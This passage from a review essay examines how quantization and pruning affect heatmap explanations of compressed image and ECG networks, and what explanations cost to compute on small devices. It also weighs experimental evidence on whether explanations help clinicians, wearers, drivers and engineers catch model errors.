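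That network's outputs changed too. For one photograph of a bicycle, its confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at INT8, but the label stayed the same, so accuracy was unaffected. An explanation should change when confidence falls that much. Comparing only the labels before and after compression therefore overstates how often explanations change for no reason.

### Equal scores for different heatmaps

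Rabbi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, and scored each heatmap by its insertion area minus its deletion area, where a larger gap is better. They conclude that the heatmaps remain faithful even at INT4. For DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, the gap was 0.368 before quantization and 0.364 at INT4. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, it was 0.156 before quantization, 0.179 at INT8 and 0.141 at INT4.

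The conclusion is a little too general. With LIME, VGG19's gap fell from 0.425 to 0.336 at INT4, while MobileNetV2's rose from 0.056 to 0.153 at INT8. The original MobileNetV2 heatmaps, with a gap of 0.056, also barely passed the test, so they had little faithfulness to lose. DenseNet161's LIME heatmaps were the most stable of all, but their gap was only 0.110.

Oddly, quantization changed EfficientNet-B0's heatmaps almost completely but left their scores about the same. Perhaps the quantized network uses different parts of the image, and its new heatmaps describe it as well as the old ones described the original. Or the test may be too coarse to distinguish good heatmaps from mediocre ones, which is plausible because photographs contain so much redundant information. Rabbi and colleagues read the steady scores as a sign that quantization does not noticeably change which features matter,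 but equal scores cannot show that. A better experiment would delete pixels from the quantized network's input in the order given by the original network's heatmap. If the quantized network's output fell as fast as it does with its own heatmap, the difference between the heatmaps would hardly matter.

For a small number of images, the original network gave the right label and the quantized network gave the wrong one. On these images, the average Grad-CAM correlation was negative for every network, from −0.05 to −0.63 at INT8, and the top-20% overlap was generally below 0.12. Rabbi and colleagues infer that the quantized network made these mistakes because it relied on different parts of the image.

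The heatmaps may differ simply because they explain different labels. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, so if each heatmap explained the label that its own network chose, one would mark evidence for pizza and the other evidence for steak. These are likely to be in different places even if the network uses the image much as it did before. Computing both heatmaps for the same label would show whether this accounts for the difference.

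The study has other limits. The researchers rounded only the weights, while many devices also round the numbers that pass between layers. They describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but give no figures. Their task, telling pizza from steak, is also very different from finding a pedestrian at dusk, so the results are better evidence that explanations can change than of how much they would change in a car or a heart monitor.

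### The original model or the one on the device

Rabbi and colleagues end by asking whether an explanation should reflect the original model or the compressed one that people use. The answer depends on what someone wants the explanation for.

A doctor reviewing an alert needs an explanation of the network that produced it. If the watch runs an INT8 copy and the manufacturer's server computes heatmaps from the fp32 original, the doctor sees an explanation of a network that did not raise the alert. For a network like EfficientNet-B0, the explanations from the two versions could have little in common, and the doctor could not tell from the screen. An accident investigator has the same problem, with more at stake.

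A safety engineer also has a reason to compare the compressed detector with the original. She may have inspected 300 heatmaps from the fp32 pedestrian detector and cited them in a safety case. If the compressed detector produces nearly the same heatmaps on a fresh sample of frames, she has reason to think her evidence still applies. If it doesn't, she has to inspect new heatmaps from the compressed detector. The degree of similarity doesn't determine whether the new heatmaps are right. For example, if the original relied on painted crossings, the compressed copy will probably rely on them too.

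Park and colleagues treat the original as the standard, and they have some evidence for this. They compressed an image network in several ways and compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with outlines people had drawn around the objects, using only images the network still classified correctly.

| Network | Parameters | Overlap with outline (AUC) | Highest point inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 million | 88.79 | 80.21% |
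| Individual weights removed | 0.53 million | 84.13 | 75.43% |
| Whole channels removed | 3.27 million | 79.98 | 75.29% |
| Small network trained to imitate the original | 0.29 million | 78.74 | 67.26% |

Park and colleagues conclude that compressed networks "pay attention to *wrong* places". But comparing heatmaps with object outlines only tests how plausible the heatmaps look. Park and colleagues also suggest that a smaller network has less capacity for its usual procedure and relies on shortcuts instead. If so, a heatmap that shifts from the bus to the road could accurately reflect a worse network, which an engineer would want to know about before release.

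### Removing weights

The rows of that table with removed weights are examples of pruning. Removing individual weights, usually those closest to zero, leaves gaps that ordinary chips can't use to run faster. Removing whole channels makes the network smaller and faster but tends to reduce accuracy more.

In the four-input model, pruning the two smallest weights leaves 0.70 and −0.28, and the output falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Developers usually fine-tune the pruned network, training it a little more to recover its accuracy. Changing −0.28 to −0.20 would restore the output to 0.50, but it would also change the attribution of an input that pruning had not affected.

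Explanations can fail even when no prediction changes. In 2024, Hanxiao Tan removed the neurons that seemed least important, without fine-tuning, so that the predictions stayed the same. The explanations could still collapse, according to Suwal and colleagues' summary of the work.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) offers a likely mechanism for how pruning damages Grad-CAM heatmaps, based on experiments with medical images. Removing the smallest weights left the feature maps about as strong as before, but under heavy pruning the gradients Grad-CAM uses to combine them collapsed, making the heatmap meaningless. SNIP, another pruning method, did better, perhaps because it keeps the connections that most affect the training loss, which tends to preserve gradients.

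### Pruned traffic-sign classifiers

By contrast, Suwal and colleagues concluded that pruning improves explanations. They trained VGG-16 networks on American and German traffic signs and pruned them in three ways. Two methods removed about 20% of the individual weights, and the third removed 10% of the network in whole structures such as filters. They pruned some networks before training and others afterwards, with and without fine-tuning.

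On the American signs, the original network was right 97.6% of the time. Pruning and fine-tuning lowered accuracy to between 94.9% and 95.4%, roughly doubling the error rate. Pruning whole structures before training lowered accuracy to 91.3%. On the German signs, most of the pruned networks did about as well as the original. Removing a fifth of the weights is mild for compression; Park and colleagues removed about 97% in one test.

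The pruned networks' heatmaps looked clearer, and on a pedestrian sign they followed the outline of the figure. Suwal and colleagues measured how concentrated the attributions were with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 when one pixel has the entire score. They expected pruning to raise the index, but for the VGG networks it rose by at most 0.01 and in most cases stayed the same or fell slightly. Structured pruning before training lowered it by 0.21 to 0.25 on the American signs.

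They respond that the index does not capture the visible improvement. That is possible, because the scores in a heatmap can move onto the outline of a figure without becoming more concentrated. But the clearer heatmaps are a few selected examples, while the index covers many images, so the index should carry more weight until somebody measures the apparent improvement.

The main evidence for better faithfulness comes from ROAD, the removal test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. On the American signs, accuracy fell faster for nearly all of the pruned networks as the top-ranked pixels were removed. Suwal and colleagues take the steeper drop to mean that the heatmaps identified more important pixels. But a more fragile network would also show a steeper drop, because losing any pixels would reduce its accuracy more, however the heatmap ranked them.

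Removing random pixels from both networks would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose that removing 20% of the pixels had these effects on accuracy (the numbers are invented):

| Network | No pixels removed | Random pixels removed | Top-ranked pixels removed | Extra loss due to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| Pruned | 95% | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

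The pruned network's curve is twice as steep, but given the published results, its heatmaps could still be no better at finding the important pixels. A second type of network, ResNet-18, had an almost flat curve before pruning. Suwal and colleagues took this to suggest that its heatmaps were unfaithful, but a robust network that can recognize a traffic sign from whatever pixels remain would also have a flat curve. On the German traffic signs, where pruning reduced accuracy only slightly, the curves of the pruned and original networks overlapped.

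Pruning can also make faithfulness scores misleadingly low. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from language models and found that their faithfulness scores often fell. It attributes part of the drop to the pruned models' lower confidence, since the scores are calculated from confidence. Confidence also distorted Florez-Zela's deletion scores for pedestrian detections.

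*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, avoids the problem of unequal accuracy. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognize ten kinds of object and pruned it by up to 70%. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained the network again. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%.

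This time the Gini index rose with pruning, then levelled off. The plain gradient's ROAD results were best at about 20% pruning. Integrated Gradients' results did not improve until pruning exceeded 30%, and were best between 50% and 70%. So the best amount of pruning depends on the explanation method.

Suwal and colleagues also extracted the visual concepts that the network used to recognize a parachute. The unpruned network relied on brightly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, unrelated textures and water scenes appeared, and at 70% most of the concepts were mixed or irrelevant. The Integrated Gradients heatmaps got their best faithfulness scores when the network's concepts made the least sense. A heatmap can faithfully describe a network with muddled concepts, and it would then be useful for rejecting that network. The heavily pruned network may also simply have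 been more fragile, as with the traffic signs. Some of the change could come from retraining alone, which a comparison between several unpruned networks would reveal.

### Training a small network to keep its heatmaps

Park and colleagues propose adding the attributions to what the compressed network has to learn. Let $M_t$ be the original network's heatmap for a training image and $M_s$ the compressed network's. During fine-tuning, the compressed network minimizes its usual error $L$ plus a penalty for differing from the original:

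$$L + \beta \left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s \rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t \rVert} \right\rVert$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much the match matters. Dividing each heatmap by its overall size means only the pattern has to match. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, for the class that the original network ranked first.

This worked well by the paper's own measure. For the network with 0.29 million parameters, overlap with the drawn outlines rose from 78.74 to 88.06, and its highest point fell inside the outline 79.12% of the time, up from 67.26%. These scores are almost as good as those of an original network more than fifty times its size.

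It is less certain that the small network now works like the original. Training directly on a heatmap can produce a network with the right Grad-CAM pattern whose output depends on something else. Park and colleagues recognized this risk, and one version of their method randomly drops channels from the heatmaps to keep the small network from merely copying their superficial pattern. An engineer could also check by using an explanation method that was not used in training or by editing the image. If the small network's bus score falls when she removes the road but the original's does not, the matching heatmaps are misleading.

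The method also requires training, so it cannot help a developer who, like Rabbi and colleagues, quantizes a finished network without retraining it.

### Medical images and heart signals

Rounding can be part of training too, so that the network adapts to it. Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices*, did this with endoscopy images of the gut. Their method limits each number passing between layers to a learned maximum $\alpha$ and then rounds it to one of $2^k$ levels:

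$$y_q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(y\,\frac{2^k-1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{\alpha}{2^k-1}$$

The quantized network was right 79.05% of the time, against 77.48% for a comparison network. Lavaei and colleagues call its saliency maps robust, but support this with a few pictures and do not measure how closely the maps match those of an unquantized network.

None of these compression experiments used an ECG or a pulse signal, but there is reason to expect that coarse rounding would distort the small P wave of an ECG. Suppose a device rounds the signal with the formula above, $\alpha$ is the height of the R wave, and the P wave is 12% as tall. With 8 bits, the P wave spans about 31 levels and keeps its shape. With 4 bits, its peak is at 1.8 steps, which rounds to 2, so the whole wave consists of the levels 0, 1 and 2 and might look the same as a small ripple of noise.

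A network could still detect AF well from such a signal, because the tall R waves show the irregular rhythm. Its accuracy might therefore hardly change even if it stopped using P waves altogether. A heatmap from the fp32 original that highlights the missing P waves would then mislead a cardiologist about how the watch detected AF. This is only a prediction, but it would be easy to test.

### What a small device can compute

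The software on a small device typically computes outputs but not gradients, and a backward pass would need extra memory to hold intermediate results. The software also often uses whole-number arithmetic, which makes the exact gradient almost useless, because a rounded number stays level and then jumps, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere. During training, Lavaei and colleagues compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Anyone who draws a gradient heatmap for such a network has to do something similar, so the heatmap describes a smooth approximation of the network on the device. If only the weights are rounded, this isn't necessary, because a workstation can load the rounded weights and compute ordinary gradients.

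Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, looked for explanation methods that would fit on a generic microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory. Setting aside memory for the system and the network left 184 kB for explanations. They ruled out Grad-CAM for the chip because it needs gradients, and kept CAM, an older, related method.

CAM works when the class score is a weighted sum of the average values of the last feature maps, $f = \sum_k w_k \bar{A}^k$. The slope of the score with respect to any cell of map $k$ is $w_k/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of cells. The weights $w_k$ are already stored in the network, so the device can add up the weighted feature maps without a backward pass. Dehghani and colleagues estimated that this would take about 28 kB.

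They tested 67 variants of such methods on a skin-lesion classifier with 66.8% accuracy. Plain CAM, with a seven-by-seven grid, had a stability of 0.82 and a fidelity of 0.94 relative to the other variants. Shrinking the grid to a single cell raised stability to a perfect 1.00 but lowered fidelity to 0.05. A single cell gives every image the same uniform colour, much like the constant explanation that Sengupta and colleagues tested.

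Dehghani and colleagues had language models propose methods for different kinds of user, and one of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, made the final choice. For the clinical profile, their rules required the variant with the highest fidelity, so the model had no real choice. They ran nothing on the chip itself. Their timings come from another computer, their memory figures are estimates, and they did not measure energy.

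### A time and energy budget

LIME and similar methods need no gradients, so they suit the device's software, but they run the model many times, which takes time and energy. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, put LIME and SHAP at more than 1,000 runs per explanation. Florez-Zela used 2,000 masks for D-RISE. The table assumes that one run takes 5 ms and that a backward pass takes twice as long, if the device can compute gradients.

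| Method | Work for one explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | The run that produces the output | 5 ms |
| Plain gradient | 1 run and 1 backward pass | 15 ms |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 runs and 50 backward passes | 0.75 s |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP, 1,000 samples | 1,000 runs | 5 s |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 2,000 runs | 10 s |

A heart monitor that analyses a new 30-second window every 30 seconds could complete a 10-second explanation before the next window was ready. It could also reduce the work by dividing the recording into fewer pieces. With ten pieces, it could try all 1,024 combinations in about five seconds, which would eliminate sampling noise.

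A camera that takes 30 frames a second allows 33 ms per frame. Only CAM and the plain gradient run within that time. D-RISE would need 10 seconds, during which 300 frames would arrive and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 metres.

Energy is a tighter limit for the watch. A monitor that analyzes 30-second windows runs its network 2,880 times a day, so an explanation that requires 2,000 runs uses as much computation as nearly 17 hours of normal monitoring. Explaining an occasional alert might be acceptable, especially since the sensor, screen and radio also use the battery. Explaining every window would multiply the network's energy use by about 2,000.

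### Explaining on a server, or later

A device can instead send its input to a server. Singh and Roy designed a service that also stores and reuses explanations. When a request arrives, the server looks for an earlier input that resembles the new one and has the same prediction. If it finds one, it returns the old explanation. If the model version has changed, it first runs the network on 15 altered inputs to check that the old explanation still predicts the outputs well enough.

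In Singh and Roy's tests, the service took 42 ms on average, compared with 68 ms for a nearby server without stored explanations, 95 ms for a distant one and 127 ms for the device alone. About 72% of requests could reuse an explanation. The tests covered factory inspection, driving and patients' vital signs, but Singh and Roy don't name the datasets or models. The 127 ms they report for one LIME explanation is also surprisingly fast. If the explanation did take more than 1,000 runs, each run took about an eighth of a millisecond on hardware such as a Raspberry Pi, which would be possible for a tiny network but hard to believe for one that interprets road scenes.

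Reusing explanations is a more basic problem. Singh and Roy assume that similar inputs with the same prediction have similar explanations, but earlier experiments called that stability into question. One patient's AF alert might depend on the rhythm and another's on the missing P waves, even if the server classes the two recordings as similar. A doctor would then see a heatmap computed from another patient's recording. That may be tolerable for factory parts that all look the same, but a clinician should at least know when an explanation has been reused.

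Singh and Roy also say that such delays would probably not suit real-time control, but a car does not need a heatmap to brake. People mostly study a pedestrian detector's heatmaps before release or after an incident, and doctors mostly read theirs at an appointment. For these uses, the device only has to store enough data to reconstruct the decision later.

| Where the explanation is computed | Heart monitor | Pedestrian detector | Main weakness |
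|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | CAM at any time, or about 1,000 runs after an alert | CAM, or a plain gradient if the software allows it | Coarse heatmaps, or a drained battery |
| On a server, at once | Any method, if the phone has a connection | Too slow to influence driving | The server may explain another version of the network, or another recording |
| Later, from stored data | Any method | Any method, for the frames that the car kept | Missing frames or a missing copy of the network |

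Storing a heart monitor's data is easy, since a single-lead ECG at 250 two-byte samples a second takes up about 43 MB a day. The manufacturer also has to keep every version of the compressed network and record which one was running. An investigator can then run that version on a workstation in the same integer arithmetic and confirm that it reproduces the stored output. If it does, she can use LIME or Kernel SHAP to explain the network that raised the alarm, running it as many times as she likes.

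One high-definition colour camera in a car generates about 670 GB an hour before compression, so the car can store only some frames. If it keeps those around hard braking, it will lose many of the frames in which it missed a pedestrian and did not brake. Video compression saves space but alters the pixels, so the detector may give a stored frame a different score from the one it gave on the road. Storing the original score with each frame would at least show when that has happened.

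## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A cardiologist could have a faithful, stable heatmap from the exact network that raised an alarm and still act on a false alarm or dismiss a real one. Only experiments with people can show whether the heatmap makes either mistake less likely.

### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. The Copenhagen dispatchers who rarely acted on correct cardiac arrest alerts were underrelying on the software.

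An explanation can reduce one of these mistakes while increasing the other. Suppose that a heart monitor raises 100 alerts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and that heatmaps make doctors more inclined to believe all of them (the numbers are invented):

| | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74 |
| With heatmaps | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

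The doctors make more good decisions with heatmaps, but they catch only 50% of the errors instead of 70%. The result depends on how often the monitor is wrong. If half of the alerts were wrong and the doctors behaved the same way, heatmaps would reduce good decisions from 72.5 to 70 in every 100. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

Asking people whether they trust a system doesn't measure whether explanations help them catch its errors. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey in acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. The extra trust is useful only if it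 goes to the right outputs. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge as giving clinicians enough confidence to use AI willingly without leading them to make wrong decisions by following it.

People are also unreliable judges of how an explanation affects them. Nicolson and colleagues cite a prescribing experiment by Nagendran and others that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their decisions.

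### A biased model with a revealing heatmap

The most informative experiment on clinicians is a randomized study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

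Participants first saw two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap over the X-ray with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

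The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and had expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the model.

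| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps (95% interval) | Change in accuracy with heatmaps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The interval is a little less decisive, since it includes both a recovery of more than half the loss and a small additional harm. But it excludes anything close to a full recovery, even though the heatmaps pointed to the fault.

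The Hospitalist reports that most of the decline in diagnostic performance without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A false atrial fibrillation alert could lead to the same kind of mistake.

If the point estimates are right, predictions without heatmaps help clinicians overall only when fewer than about one in five is biased, because a biased prediction does more harm than an unbiased one does good ($2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) \approx 0.20$). With heatmaps, the limit rises to about one in three. The difference between these limits is far from certain, but in either case a hospital would do much better to find a biased model before installing it than to rely on clinicians to notice the bias.

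One reason for the failure may be that the participants had to infer so much. A clinician who saw the heatmap highlight the bones had to realize that the model was responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model was using age as a shortcut. She might just as easily have decided that the heatmap was bad and the prediction was fine.

### Scans, sleep recordings and referrals

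Nicolson and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation. Their model estimated a fetus's age from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images, and its explanations showed those training images with heatmaps. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age for 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with its explanation as well.

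The study measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer estimates a gestational age of 210 days, sees the model's estimate of 224 and settles on 217. She has moved halfway toward the model's estimate, which gives its advice a weight of 0.5. This was sensible if the true age is 222 days, because the model was closer than she was, but she over-relied on the model if the true age is 208 days. Nicolson and colleagues judge the behaviour by whether the person relied on the model when it was the better of the two, rather than by the final error.

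| Ten clinicians' results | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates helped the clinicians a great deal. In the last column, only the rise in confidence was statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

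The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a consistent improvement within individuals harder to detect. Individual results varied widely. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Unlike in the prescribing experiment, participants who said the explanations helped tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who these participants would be.

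*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. When they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, accuracy was 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied primary care decisions about referring patients with glaucoma, an eye disease, to a specialist. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, they found that post hoc explanations increased overreliance on incorrect recommendations. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people working with it were right less often.

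The results most relevant to a heart monitor are more encouraging. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight sleep medicine practitioners as they marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. Each practitioner reviewed about twelve hours of recordings. They marked arousals without AI, with AI suggestions alone, or with suggestions and explanations. They received the AI's help either from the start or after marking the recordings themselves, as a check on their work.

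For each suggestion, the software computed DeepLIFT scores at the moment the network identified as the most likely start of an arousal. It showed the ten most important channels over a 60-second window and left out negative and weak scores. When practitioners used the explained suggestions to check their own finished marks, their median performance on individual events was about 30% better than with unexplained suggestions.

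This is the best evidence so far that attributions can help experts read long physiological recordings, but it has two weaknesses. The explained version also included the network's confidence and its decision threshold, so the attributions may not have caused the improvement. One of the two standards for judging performance was the clinical standard used to train the network, so a practitioner who agreed with the network more often would tend to score better by that standard, whether or not she caught more of its errors.

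Most practitioners preferred help from the start, which was faster, although checking afterwards gave better counts of arousals. Choosing between the two arrangements by a satisfaction survey would therefore have led to less accurate counts.

Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites an experiment that varied whether recommendations were correct. Clinicians given explanations did better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But the review also lists this experiment among three in which reliance was associated with overreliance or a related bias. Clinicians can do better overall and still rely too much on the advice, as the invented alerts above show. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports that whether the AI was correct and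 what clinicians thought of AI beforehand had more consistent effects than explanations did.

### People who wear the device

Researchers have rarely tested explanations on the people who wear monitors. Abdelaal and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of explainable AI for wearables, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that only five tested the explanations with users. None of the five tested them with clinicians, although several of the other papers had built models for clinicians.

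Three of the five studies involved healthy people, and two involved patients with raised blood pressure. The shortest was a survey that took each person about four to six minutes and compared two ways of wording a daily step goal. In another, participants used a stress-monitoring app for 25 days and then gave interviews. The longest followed patients for six months while they received lifestyle advice by text message. The researchers collected survey answers, interviews and logs, including scores for perceived stress, commitment to a goal and trust. None of these measures counts how often a wearer recognized a wrong output.

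Errors in an AF alert are harder for a wearer to catch than errors in a step goal, because she has little else to compare the alert with. She cannot feel most episodes and probably cannot read an ECG. If a heatmap leads her to ignore a correct alert, she may never see a doctor, whereas believing a false alert leads to some worry and an appointment. An explanation for the wearer therefore probably shouldn't encourage her to judge the alert. It could cover what the device measured and what to do next, and leave the diagnosis to somebody with an ECG.

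### Drivers and passengers

A driver who may have to take over from an automated car also needs appropriate reliance. She should take control only when the car is about to make a mistake, since taking over unnecessarily can cause a crash too. An experiment on explanations for drivers would have to include situations where the car is about to make a mistake and situations where it isn't, and count both missed and unnecessary takeovers. A questionnaire about trust would not show whether a driver who felt reassured by an explanation reacted too late.

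None of the experiments above involved drivers, and their timings suggest that little of the medical evidence applies to driving. With explanations, the sonographers in Nicolson's study took an average of 19.6 seconds per image. A car at 100 km/h travels about 540 metres in that time. Even if the driver only glances at a heatmap for two seconds, the car travels 56 metres while the driver isn't looking at the road.

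*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links overreliance partly to time pressure. This is another reason to doubt that a driver with only a few seconds to take in an explanation would use it to catch an error. A passenger in a fully automated car cannot correct the steering, so an explanation can only affect whether she feels comfortable or chooses to ride again, and it does harm if it makes her more comfortable in a dangerous car.

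### Engineers looking for a shortcut

Engineers and accident investigators have days to study an explanation, and they can follow up a suspicious heatmap with further tests. This should be the easiest setting for explanations to help people catch errors, and they sometimes do. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, so the predictions could go wrong if visiting patterns changed.

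A priest's visit, like the word "Posting" in Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier, is easy to recognize as an odd basis for a prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also expose shortcuts in images when the examiner doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

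To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it. To count as sound, a network had to switch fewer than 10% of the images for every cue.

They then compared the heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. In each pair below, the first number is the similarity for a network that relied on the tag, and the second is the similarity for a network that ignored it. A value of 1 means the heatmaps are identical.

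| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network used it, but almost as strongly when the network did not. For the dogs, the plain gradient marked the tag more strongly when the network ignored it. An engineer relying on these heatmaps could reject a good model because of a tag it ignored. No method reliably revealed when a network used the blurred background.

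An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may also have only untagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the heatmaps gave no clear sign of the shortcut. But the heatmaps did differ between the two networks. For three of the four methods, their similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own guide. An engineer with only one network would have no sound network to compare it with, and would not know what the difference meant.

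A separate experiment with 200 people is therefore more persuasive. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad, TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance, and a ranking of influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

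| Explanation | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to a neutral 3, so they were of some use, but a neutral rating would not stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model.

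*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods for this purpose. A better score would show that an explanation contains a clue to the shortcut, but an engineer would still have to notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who use attributions to first identify a cue they suspect the model relies on, then choose images that contain it and explain the score for the class it should favour. For example, to test whether a pedestrian detector relies on painted crossings, an engineer would explain the pedestrian score on frames that contain crossings. The heatmap may mark the crossing even if the detector ignores it, so the engineer should then remove the crossing and run the detector again.

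An accident investigator has an advantage over an engineer testing a detector before release, because she already has a frame on which the detector failed. Whatever caused the failure is probably in that frame. A heatmap that suggests three wrong causes along with the right one still saves her time, because she can test each in turn.

### Better presentation and better training

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad displays on unprepared people. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggested that clinicians might need more training with explanations and that text might work better than images.

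Some evidence supports this reply. Kraft and colleagues cite a radiography experiment by Prinster and others in which explanations of local features improved accuracy more than comparisons with prototypes did. They also cite Buçinca and others, who found that people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think, an approach called cognitive forcing. The sleep practitioners did best when they had to finish their own marks before seeing the AI's, which may have had a similar effect.

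Other results count against it. Some participants in Adebayo's experiment were warned that shortcuts were possible, and many of them had trained models themselves, but those shown SmoothGrad heatmaps still did not reject the faulty classifier. The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment were supposed to be unmistakable. Prinster's radiologists also became more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

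A text explanation could be clearer, and "This model predicts pneumonia mainly because the patient is over 80" would probably alert most doctors. But software can generate that sentence only if somebody has already worked out that the highlighted bones indicate age, and a developer who knows this should correct the model instead. Training doctors has a similar limit, because it is easier to teach them to recognize known faults than new ones.

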